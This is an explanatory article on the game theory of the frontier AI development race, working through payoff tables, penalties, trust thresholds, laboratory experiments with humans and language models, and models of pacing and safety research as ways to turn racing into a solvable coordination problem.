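# Turning an AI development race into a coordination problem that can be solved

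## What it means to turn a race into a coordination problem

In an AI development race, companies or countries compete to build more capable artificial intelligence first, and they may take less care in order to move faster. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They worry that each participant may choose sensibly for itself and all of them may still end up with an outcome none of them wanted. Turning the race into a coordination problem means changing the incentives so that holding back together becomes a stable choice.

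The participants that matter most are the frontier developers, meaning companies that build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) and Meta. Chinese companies compete with them. The chief executive of one, Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment behind it, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

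Any of these companies might fear holding back alone because a rival could then gain the advantages of being first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were then at OpenAI, list what the first company to build a new kind of system may gain: a product that rivals cannot yet copy, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and research talent. Care, meanwhile, takes money and time, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people outside the company. The paper adds that coming first is not always an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's spending. Its argument applies where being first is worth at least a moderate amount.

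People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), one of several calls that year for a way to slow down, 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Some officials make the same argument about countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

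### Two developers and four outcomes

Suppose two evenly matched developers each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between restraint and racing. Restraint means keeping to an agreed limit on the pace or risk of development. Racing means developing faster or less carefully than the limit allows. A developer that restrains itself can still compete in any way the limit allows.

Each unit of payoff stands for $10 billion, and the payoffs cover everything the developer cares about, including its own losses if something goes wrong. If both developers hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Askell and colleagues explain that each would get less if both race than if both hold back because they would end up in much the same position relative to each other, but with riskier systems.

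| One developer's payoff | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 3 |
| Race, with expected penalty E | 8 − E | 3 − E |

Setting aside the last row for now, if the other developer shows restraint, a developer earns $80 billion by racing and $60 billion by showing restraint. If the other developer races, it earns $30 billion by racing and nothing by showing restraint. Racing earns more in both cases. The other developer has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both race and earn $30 billion each, when they could have earned $60 billion each by both showing restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

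An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium here, because a developer that switched to restraint would drop from 3 to 0. Mutual restraint is not, because either developer could rise from 6 to 8 by switching to racing. Promises do not help, because even a developer certain of the other's restraint would do better by racing.

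The rest of the argument uses two differences between payoffs in the table. The temptation is what a developer gains by racing instead of holding back when the other holds back (8 − 6 = 2). The exposure is what a developer loses by holding back instead of racing when the other races (3 − 0 = 3). The temptation matters to a developer that expects the other to hold back, and the exposure matters to one that expects the other to race.

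### What a penalty does to the game

Now let any party that races face a penalty. Who imposes it can wait. What enters the calculation is the expected penalty, E, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that a party that races will actually suffer it. A $50 billion sanction with an even chance of landing gives an expected penalty of $25 billion, or 2.5 units, and so does a $100 billion sanction with one chance in four. (This treats a developer as caring only about averages, which a company facing bankruptcy might not.)

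The penalty lowers both payoffs from racing but does not change the payoffs from restraint, as the last row of the table shows.

- If the other restrains, restraint pays more when 6 > 8 − E, which means E > 2.
- If the other races, restraint pays more when 0 > 3 − E, which means E > 3.

The two cut-offs are the temptation and the exposure. If the expected penalty is below 2, neither condition holds and the dilemma remains. Even a $30 billion fine with a 50% chance of being imposed gives an expected penalty of only 1.5, so a lone racer would still get 6.5, against 6 for restraint.

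Between 2 and 3, the first condition holds and the second does not, so each developer does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and both developers prefer mutual restraint. This is a coordination problem, which game theorists also call an assurance game or a stag hunt. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

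What a developer should do in this middle range depends on how far it trusts the other. Let p be the probability it gives to the other's restraint. The comparison comes from Askell and colleagues, with the penalty added:

- Restraint brings 6 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 6p.
- Racing brings 8 − E with probability p and 3 − E otherwise, so its expected value is p(8 − E) + (1 − p)(3 − E), which simplifies to 5p + 3 − E.
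- Restraint pays more when 6p > 5p + 3 − E, which means p > 3 − E.

The trust threshold, 3 − E, is the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which one's own restraint is the better choice. It is 90% at E = 2.1, 50% at E = 2.5 and 10% at E = 2.9. Within this range, each additional $1 billion of expected penalty lowers the required trust by ten percentage points. With no penalty, restraint would require a probability above 3, which is impossible, so promises are useless in the original game.

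Above 3 both conditions hold. Restraint is the better reply to either choice, and trust no longer matters.

| Expected penalty | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Race (8 against 6) | Race (3 against 0) | Mutual racing | No amount is enough |
| 1.5 | Race (6.5 against 6) | Race (1.5 against 0) | Mutual racing | No amount is enough |
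| 2.5 | Restrain (6 against 5.5) | Race (0.5 against 0) | Both | Above 50% |
| 3.5 | Restrain (6 against 4.5) | Restrain (0 against −0.5) | Mutual restraint | None |

In this example, the middle range exists only because exposure is larger than temptation. If a lone racer got 10 instead of 8, the temptation would be 4 and the exposure still 3. An expected penalty of 3.5 would then produce a different game, Chicken, in which each developer wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. A designer who measured only one of the two quantities could misjudge a penalty's effect.

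### Three goals that people confuse

Proposals to slow AI development can aim at three things, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

One goal is to change the payoffs so that mutual restraint is an equilibrium, which in the example requires an expected penalty above 2. The penalty could be a fine, but the prospect of retaliation can have the same effect when the same parties meet repeatedly. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. But as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, there may be no later round in which to retaliate if the race ends once somebody builds AI able to stand in for human thought on most tasks.

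Another goal is to make restraint the equilibrium that developers expect. This matters when the payoffs already favour restraint if others hold back too, but developers doubt that they will. If E = 2.5 and each developer gives the other only a 40% chance of holding back, restraint has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.5. Both therefore race, and each can conclude that its suspicion was justified. Each also ends up with 0.5, compared with 3 without the penalty. A penalty in the middle range can therefore leave developers worse off unless something also raises their trust. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that even where incentives favour cooperation, states need ways to share information and verify what others are doing.

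The remaining goal is to have an outside authority enforce restraint. A regulator can ban an option or penalize it, and if the expected penalty exceeds 3, restraint doesn't depend on what the developers believe about each other. Enforcement is often weaker than that. An expected penalty of only 2.5 makes restraint an equilibrium, but the developers still have to expect restraint from each other.

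Private arrangements and public enforcement can also work together. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation among nuclear power operators and among chemical companies in the United States. Observers generally judge the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. The two cases are consistent with the arithmetic, though they are too few to establish that enforcement made the difference.

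Askell and colleagues take solving a collective action problem to mean making mutual cooperation rational, by lowering the trust each party needs and raising the trust it has. They trace both to five factors in the parties' beliefs and payoffs. On this view, a race has become a solvable coordination problem when mutual restraint is an equilibrium that all parties prefer to mutual racing, and when they have a practical way to raise their trust above the threshold. If two developers could reach at most 60% confidence in each other, the expected penalty would have to exceed 2.4, or $24 billion.

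### Which game developers really face

The numbers in the example are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a frontier developer would gain by racing alone. The example also simplifies the situation to two players making a single all-or-nothing choice. In reality, there are more than two developers, and they can hold back partially or breach a vague limit by accident. Researchers also disagree about the more basic question of whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

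Popular accounts describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios calls the developers' situation a classic case in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dasdan (2025) makes a stronger claim in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, arguing that racing is the better choice whatever others do and that coordination is harder to achieve than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because verification is harder and civilian and military uses are difficult to separate.

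*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the system. States that put survival first should therefore prefer mutual restraint, but they lack trust in each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, arguing that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

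Much of this disagreement is about whether the danger a party believes racing creates for itself outweighs the advantage it expects from coming first. In the model that Abraham and colleagues built, a country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both bear the same added cost from catastrophic risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than that cost, and a coordination problem when it is smaller. Raising the cost never makes holding back the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the country that holds back bears the cost anyway. A penalty that falls only on countries that accelerate could make holding back the best reply, because a country that holds back avoids the penalty.

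Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and that a state can lower the overall risk by pausing even while its rival races. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that racing is the only equilibrium until the cost of losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, racing and pausing are both equilibria. Above that, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. The firms only race when risk is low, may either race or pace when it is intermediate, and have no equilibrium of all-out racing when it is high. The same three ranges appear in two very different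 models, which is some reason to trust the pattern, but the models don't show which range real developers are in.

A developer that thinks the danger is slight may not see a dilemma. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how this can happen. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn only 1 each, so racing together is better before accumulated risk is counted. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each before accounting for their risk of ruin. Mutual racing becomes the worse outcome only when that risk exceeds about 13%. Two developers who interpret the same evidence about danger differently could therefore disagree about whether they face a dilemma, and one might not want the agreement that the other is trying to design.

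The answer may also depend on what an agreement would limit. *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Cobben, Huang and colleagues, who wrote it, had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several parties to standard games, and each risk fitted three games on average.

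While it is unclear whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma is the more demanding starting point for a designer. Askell and colleagues observe that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, while some changes that solve a stag hunt would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. If developers fear the danger more than the example supposes, a smaller penalty will be enough, but if they fear it less, an agreement that relies on trust alone will fail as soon as one of them can race undetected.

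## Finding out which incentive stands in the way

Besides penalizing racing, a designer could use a profit-sharing deal to raise the payoff from holding back, or an inspection scheme to raise trust. To choose between such measures, the designer has to know which payoff or belief keeps the developers racing. Askell and colleagues provide a checklist for this, built on a general version of the payoff table that uses letters instead of numbers. The letters are shown here beside the values from the example.

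| One developer's payoff | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | a = 6 | b = 0 |
| Race | c = 8 | d = 3 |

With p again standing for a developer's trust in the other, restraint is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Askell and colleagues name five factors that usually make this easier to satisfy:

- High trust: p is higher.
- Shared upside: a is higher, so mutual restraint brings more.
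- Low exposure: b is higher, so holding back alone costs less.
- Low advantage: c is lower, so racing alone brings less.
- Shared downside: d is lower, so mutual racing is worse for both.

The temptation defined earlier is c − a, and the exposure is d − b. Shared upside and low advantage therefore reduce c − a, while low exposure and shared downside reduce d − b.

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), an earlier paper in international relations, gave the same five conditions for cooperation between states when each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less safe.

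### Changing one factor at a time

Each row of the next table changes one factor in the example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Temptation | Exposure | Resulting game | When restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never |
| Trust rises to 100% | 2 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never |
| a rises from 6 to 9 | −1 | 3 | Coordination problem | Trust above 75% |
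| b rises from 0 to 4 | 2 | −1 | Chicken | Trust below 33% |
| c falls from 8 to 5 | −1 | 3 | Coordination problem | Trust above 75% |
| d falls from 3 to −1 | 2 | −1 | Chicken | Trust below 33% |

More trust alone narrows the advantage of racing, from 2.5 at 50% trust to 2 at full trust, but never makes restraint the better choice.

If the lone racer's payoff is cut from 8 to 5, restraint is worth 6p and racing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above 75%. Raising the payoff from mutual restraint to 9 gives the same threshold, because racing alone again yields 1 less than mutual restraint. Smaller changes may achieve nothing. If the lone racer's payoff falls only to 7, racing is still the better choice whatever the other developer does.

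Making mutual racing worse can turn the race into a game of Chicken. Suppose the payoff for mutual racing falls to −1 while a lone racer still gets 8. A developer that expects the other to race now prefers to hold back, since 0 is better than −1, but a developer that expects restraint still prefers to race. Trust therefore encourages racing, because a developer that gives the other more than a one-third chance of holding back does better by racing. Askell and colleagues note this exception to their list. Compensating a developer that holds back alone can create the same problem, as the row for b shows.

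In a single round, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if the temptation disappears, meaning c is no higher than a. The remaining factors decide how easily developers can reach that equilibrium. With c at 5, raising b from 0 to 2 lowers the trust threshold from 75% to 50%, and lowering d from 3 to 1 instead has the same effect. Better incentives can also raise trust, since each developer can see that the other has less reason to race.

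### Four strategies for the industry

Askell and colleagues translate the factors into four strategies that companies and others could use.

- Correct false beliefs. Some developers may underrate the risks, or think that their rivals' interests conflict with their own more than they really do.
- Work together on shared problems, such as safety methods, benchmarks and datasets. A ready-made safety method makes care less costly, and joint projects let companies see who is working on what.
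- Open development to oversight. A company can explain its release decisions, admit visitors to its laboratory or pay outsiders who find faults. Askell and colleagues suggest opening up in steps, which leaves less to gain from cheating at any one step. They don't recommend full openness, which could expose private data or help people misuse a system.
- Reward high standards and penalize low ones. The incentives could include public praise and criticism, legal penalties, or early access to the newest computing hardware.

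They expect each strategy to help substantially with at least one factor and do little harm to the others. They support this with arguments rather than measurements, and they give the direction of each effect but not its size. Size is decisive in the example, because a joint safety project that cut the temptation from $20 billion to $10 billion would still leave mutual racing as the only equilibrium.

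Correcting beliefs can be enough if the dilemma comes from a mistake. A developer may think a lone racer would get 8 when the true figure is 5. Once both developers know the true figure, they have a coordination problem and can work on trust. If 8 is correct, better information will only confirm that a developer gains by racing.

Rewards can have the same effect as penalties. Suppose developers that keep to the limit get early access to hardware, a benefit worth 2.5 units. Mutual restraint is then worth 8.5 units and holding back alone is worth 2.5, so the trust threshold is 50%. An expected penalty of 2.5 units for racing gives the same threshold.

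### How people respond to the payoffs

Many people cooperate in one-round prisoner's dilemma experiments even though defecting would earn them more, and researchers disagree about which payoffs influence them.

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. In games played once, the risk of cooperating alone, a measure of exposure, best explained how often people cooperated. In games with a limited number of rounds, temptation explained it best.

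*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) questions the result for games played once. It reanalyses Mengel's data using only the 36 games in which defecting always paid more and mutual cooperation gave the highest combined earnings. Neither exposure nor temptation had a significant effect, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

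They also ran their own experiments, changing one incentive at a time. In the largest, 1,609 people each played a single game. Mutual cooperation always paid 500. When mutual defection paid 200, about 59% of participants cooperated, compared with about 52% when it paid 400. Exposure and temptation made no clear difference. In a smaller experiment, where each person played eight games and could compare them, higher temptation did reduce cooperation.

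A stronger preference for mutual restraint over mutual racing may encourage developers to hold back even where restraint is not an equilibrium. But this would be a weak basis for an agreement, because if each of two developers independently held back 60% of the time, both would hold back at the same time only 36% of the time.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed a closer imitation of an AI race for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being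 the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

The payoffs are easiest to see for two simple plans, always Safe and always Unsafe. Over an average race of nine rounds, two Safe players get 59 each, as mentioned earlier, and two Unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − r) each, where r is the maximum risk. In a mixed pair, the Safe player gets 5.4 and the Unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − r).

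Always playing Safe is the best reply to itself when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − r), which requires the maximum risk, r, to be about 0.515 or more. Always playing Unsafe is the best reply to itself when 68 × (1 − r) is at least 5.4, which requires r to be about 0.921 or less. Between these values both are equilibria, and the players have a coordination problem. The trust thresholds in the table come from putting these payoffs into the inequality above.

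| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Trust needed to play Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3% |

On these figures, people should have played Safe much more readily at 90% risk than at 60%, but they chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that these rates would differ. They had also predicted that people who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task would choose Unsafe at a different rate from others, and the data did not support that either.

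The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This rate differed significantly from the other two groups' rates in a simple comparison. However, 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The two simple plans also leave out an attractive option. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, then play Safe and win the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing Safe was no longer an equilibrium at any of the three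 risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to start Safe and then copy the rival. The range from 0.515 to 0.921 therefore applies only to players who never react to each other. For a real agreement, it may be more relevant to measure what a party would gain from a small breach that is just enough to win.

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. For a participant who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by roughly 80%.

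The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, the player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. In the statistical model that the researchers planned in advance, neither the rival's last move nor race position quite reached statistical significance. Both effects are reasonable hypotheses for a new experiment to test.

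### Language models in the same race

A month later, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game for *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

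OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but it did not play like a human. Pham and colleagues used a statistical model to find what best predicted each group's choices. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to humans on this measure, at 51%, but it chose Unsafe much less often. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the best strategy given the payoffs.

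Describing a company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking rather than cautious also raised the models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore weak evidence of how people would behave, and even weaker evidence of how companies would.

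### What laboratory games cannot show about companies

Even the human experiment cannot show what payoffs a frontier developer faces. The prize was worth £2. Participants could not talk to each other, sign a contract or call on a regulator, and they knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an accident with a powerful AI system could also harm rivals and the public. Every participant also had one rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play competition caused.

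### A short diagnosis

A designer can look for the main obstacle in four steps.

1. Define the limit and estimate all four payoffs for each developer, using a small breach that could still bring an advantage. Include the outcome in which everybody holds back. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considered what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, and it favoured building. It never mentioned that neither might build.
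2. Compare racing alone with mutual restraint. If racing alone pays more, start with that gap, through penalties, rewards or a larger gain from mutual restraint. Building trust will not close it.
3. If mutual restraint pays more, calculate the trust threshold and compare it with how likely each developer thinks the others are to hold back. If trust is too low, reduce the loss from holding back alone or give developers better evidence of each other's conduct.
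4. Repeat the calculation with less favourable estimates, especially for developers that are close together at the front or that think the danger is small. Askell and colleagues expect both conditions to make cooperation harder. If a lone racer in the example might get anything from 7 to 10, the expected penalty has to exceed 4, or $40 billion, to remove the temptation in every case.

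## Using shared danger and faster safety research

If an AI disaster would ruin the developer that caused it along with its rivals, fear of that disaster might lead self-interested companies to hold back even without a regulator to impose penalties.

In the running example, suppose new evidence raises each developer's expected loss from a disaster by L units whenever either races. A lone racer then gets 8 − L, and two racers get 3 − L each. A developer that holds back while the other races gets −L, because its restraint doesn't protect it. The temptation falls from 2 to 2 − L, but the exposure stays at 3.

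Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once L is above 2, and restraint is then the better choice when trust is above 3 / (1 + L). The table compares this with an expected penalty of the same size that applies only to developers that race.

| Size in units | Trust needed with a shared danger | Trust needed with a penalty on racers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
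| 2.5 | 86% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 67% | None |
| 5 | 50% | None |

If a rival is certain to race, holding back is never the better response, however great the shared danger. The same is true in Abraham and colleagues' model. Danger can influence developers more when they watch each other and change course, which the one-round example doesn't allow.

### Two companies that can respond to each other

The model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can change speed at any time, has four parts.

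- Capability: each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. The more capable firm sets the frontier.
- Safety: a safety threshold represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- Danger: there is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and it ends both firms' profits permanently.
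- Profit: until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at a rate of e^(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, two firms that are level on the threshold both pace, meaning they move along it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if waiting gives the leader a higher payoff than racing on.

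The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For two firms that start level on the threshold, each unit of current profit is worth:

- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace, because profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk.
- 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) if both race, because profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but may end at any time.

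Pacing is worth more when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the extra growth the two firms get by racing together.

Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader even against a rival that always races if the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. A leader that slows to speed g at the threshold gives up growth in its own profit at rate (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up.

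The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two firms that start level on the threshold pacing forever.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose the hazard is 0.4, α is 2 and β is 1. The outcome then depends on how fast safety improves.

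| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Region at a hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Both |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Pacing only |

The danger is the same in every row, but faster safety progress means a firm gives up less growth by staying within the limit. With these numbers, pacing becomes possible at g = 0.6, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above g = 0.8.

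The risk of disaster can deter these firms from racing because a firm faces it even when it races alone. A firm that breaks away from a tie becomes the frontier, so it moves above the threshold as quickly as if both firms were racing, and its risk is the same. It gains only a lead over its rival. That lead stays very small if the rival sees the move and responds at once, but hidden development would let the lead grow.

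In the middle region, a firm still cannot bring about mutual pacing by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

Even the highest region doesn't guarantee safety. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a firm may lose more than it gains by waiting for safety to catch up, and under the pacing strategy it then keeps racing.

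In the lowest region, the firms don't face a dilemma because both prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. With g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, mutual racing is worth 0.417 for each unit of current profit, and mutual pacing 0.400. These values exclude the damage other people would bear. A firm that cared about those people's losses would be easier to persuade to pace.

### What threats can add

The three regions apply when firms consider only current capabilities and the current threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm's behaviour depend on everything that has happened so far, so a firm could threaten to race forever if its rival ever breaks away. They look for combinations of strategies that remain equilibria no matter what has happened before, which game theorists call subgame-perfect equilibria.

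This threat does not make permanent pacing possible at a lower hazard. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing can last only if both firms prefer it to permanent racing at every level of capability. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. At g = 0.5 in the example, the threat is useless because both firms prefer the threatened outcome.

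Below the lower cutoff, racing forever is the only outcome for firms that start tied at the threshold, provided they are impatient enough. In the example, this requires a discount rate above 4.6.

More patient firms may reach a private agreement that benefits them but still leaves the public at risk. In the middle region, if r + λ is less than α, some equilibria leave both firms better off than constant pacing does. The firms can take turns developing above the safety threshold, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own comes later.

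Fudenberg and Koh also find a limit on how dangerous any equilibrium can be when r is greater than α and g is above one half. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. If disaster were too likely, the firms would get less than this minimum, so that outcome could not be an equilibrium.

To apply these results, a designer would have to estimate the hazard, the profit effects and the speed of safety progress for real companies.

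### Faster safety research as an intervention

In this model, anyone who can raise g can alter the game without changing the companies' profits or threatening a fine. Governments and foundations could raise it by funding safety research, for example, or by helping institutions prepare for more capable systems.

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard rises at a constant or slowing rate above the threshold. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, which by itself would encourage racing. But it also reduces the extra growth that racing brings, and this discourages racing at least as much.

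If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, a small breach is almost harmless. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances nearly as fast as the firms can advance.

A different model leads to a less encouraging conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get through this period and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each puts half of its computing power into capability research.

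If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies didn't speed up, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies increase capability research to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls to 53.6%, but it would be 4.1% if a common rule also set the amount of capability research.

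The models differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume a safe speed exists. Better safety research raises that speed, so a company gains less by exceeding it. In Gan's model, no speed is completely safe, and better safety research makes extra speed less dangerous, so companies go faster. Safety research may therefore encourage more restraint if it gives developers a clear test of which systems are safe to build, as well as lowering the chance of an accident. If companies raised their capability budgets each time safety results improved, that would suggest they were responding as Gan predicts.

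Both models also simplify how safety research progresses. Fudenberg and Koh assume that g stays the same when companies slow down. But if researchers need more capable models to discover how those models fail, slower development could reduce g. In the example, a fall in g from 0.7 to 0.5 would make pacing impossible. Some safety work may need only time, in which case slower development would help. Gan assumes that safety learning continues at half its normal rate without dedicated computing power.

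*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for the finished system and for the computing power that completing it would free. In the paper's baseline case, customers are the better source if they would get more than 63.5% of the computing power after completion. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too.

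Gan also finds that safety work does more good early, because the knowledge protects against every later risk. Taking computing power from customers early in the takeoff period cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous scenario. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during that period. But the calculation covers a single regulated company, so it doesn't show whether a company with rivals would accept the plan.

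### Subsidies and pooled research

Developers give up less by holding back if care is less burdensome. A subsidy has this effect only if it depends on what the developer does. In the running example, giving every developer an extra 2 units regardless of conduct raises all four payoffs equally, so the temptation stays at 2 and the exposure at 3.

Cheap computing power is hard to target at safety because developers can also use it to improve performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and divide it between the two. A developer is more likely to win if it performs better relative to its rivals, but a disaster harms everyone.

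Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer if their systems become safer when they increase spending on safety and performance in the same proportion. If the added performance creates more risk than the added safety removes, a higher price is better. When safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, a higher price helps only if a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1%.

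In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A modest subsidy may make disaster more likely by increasing the pressure to compete.

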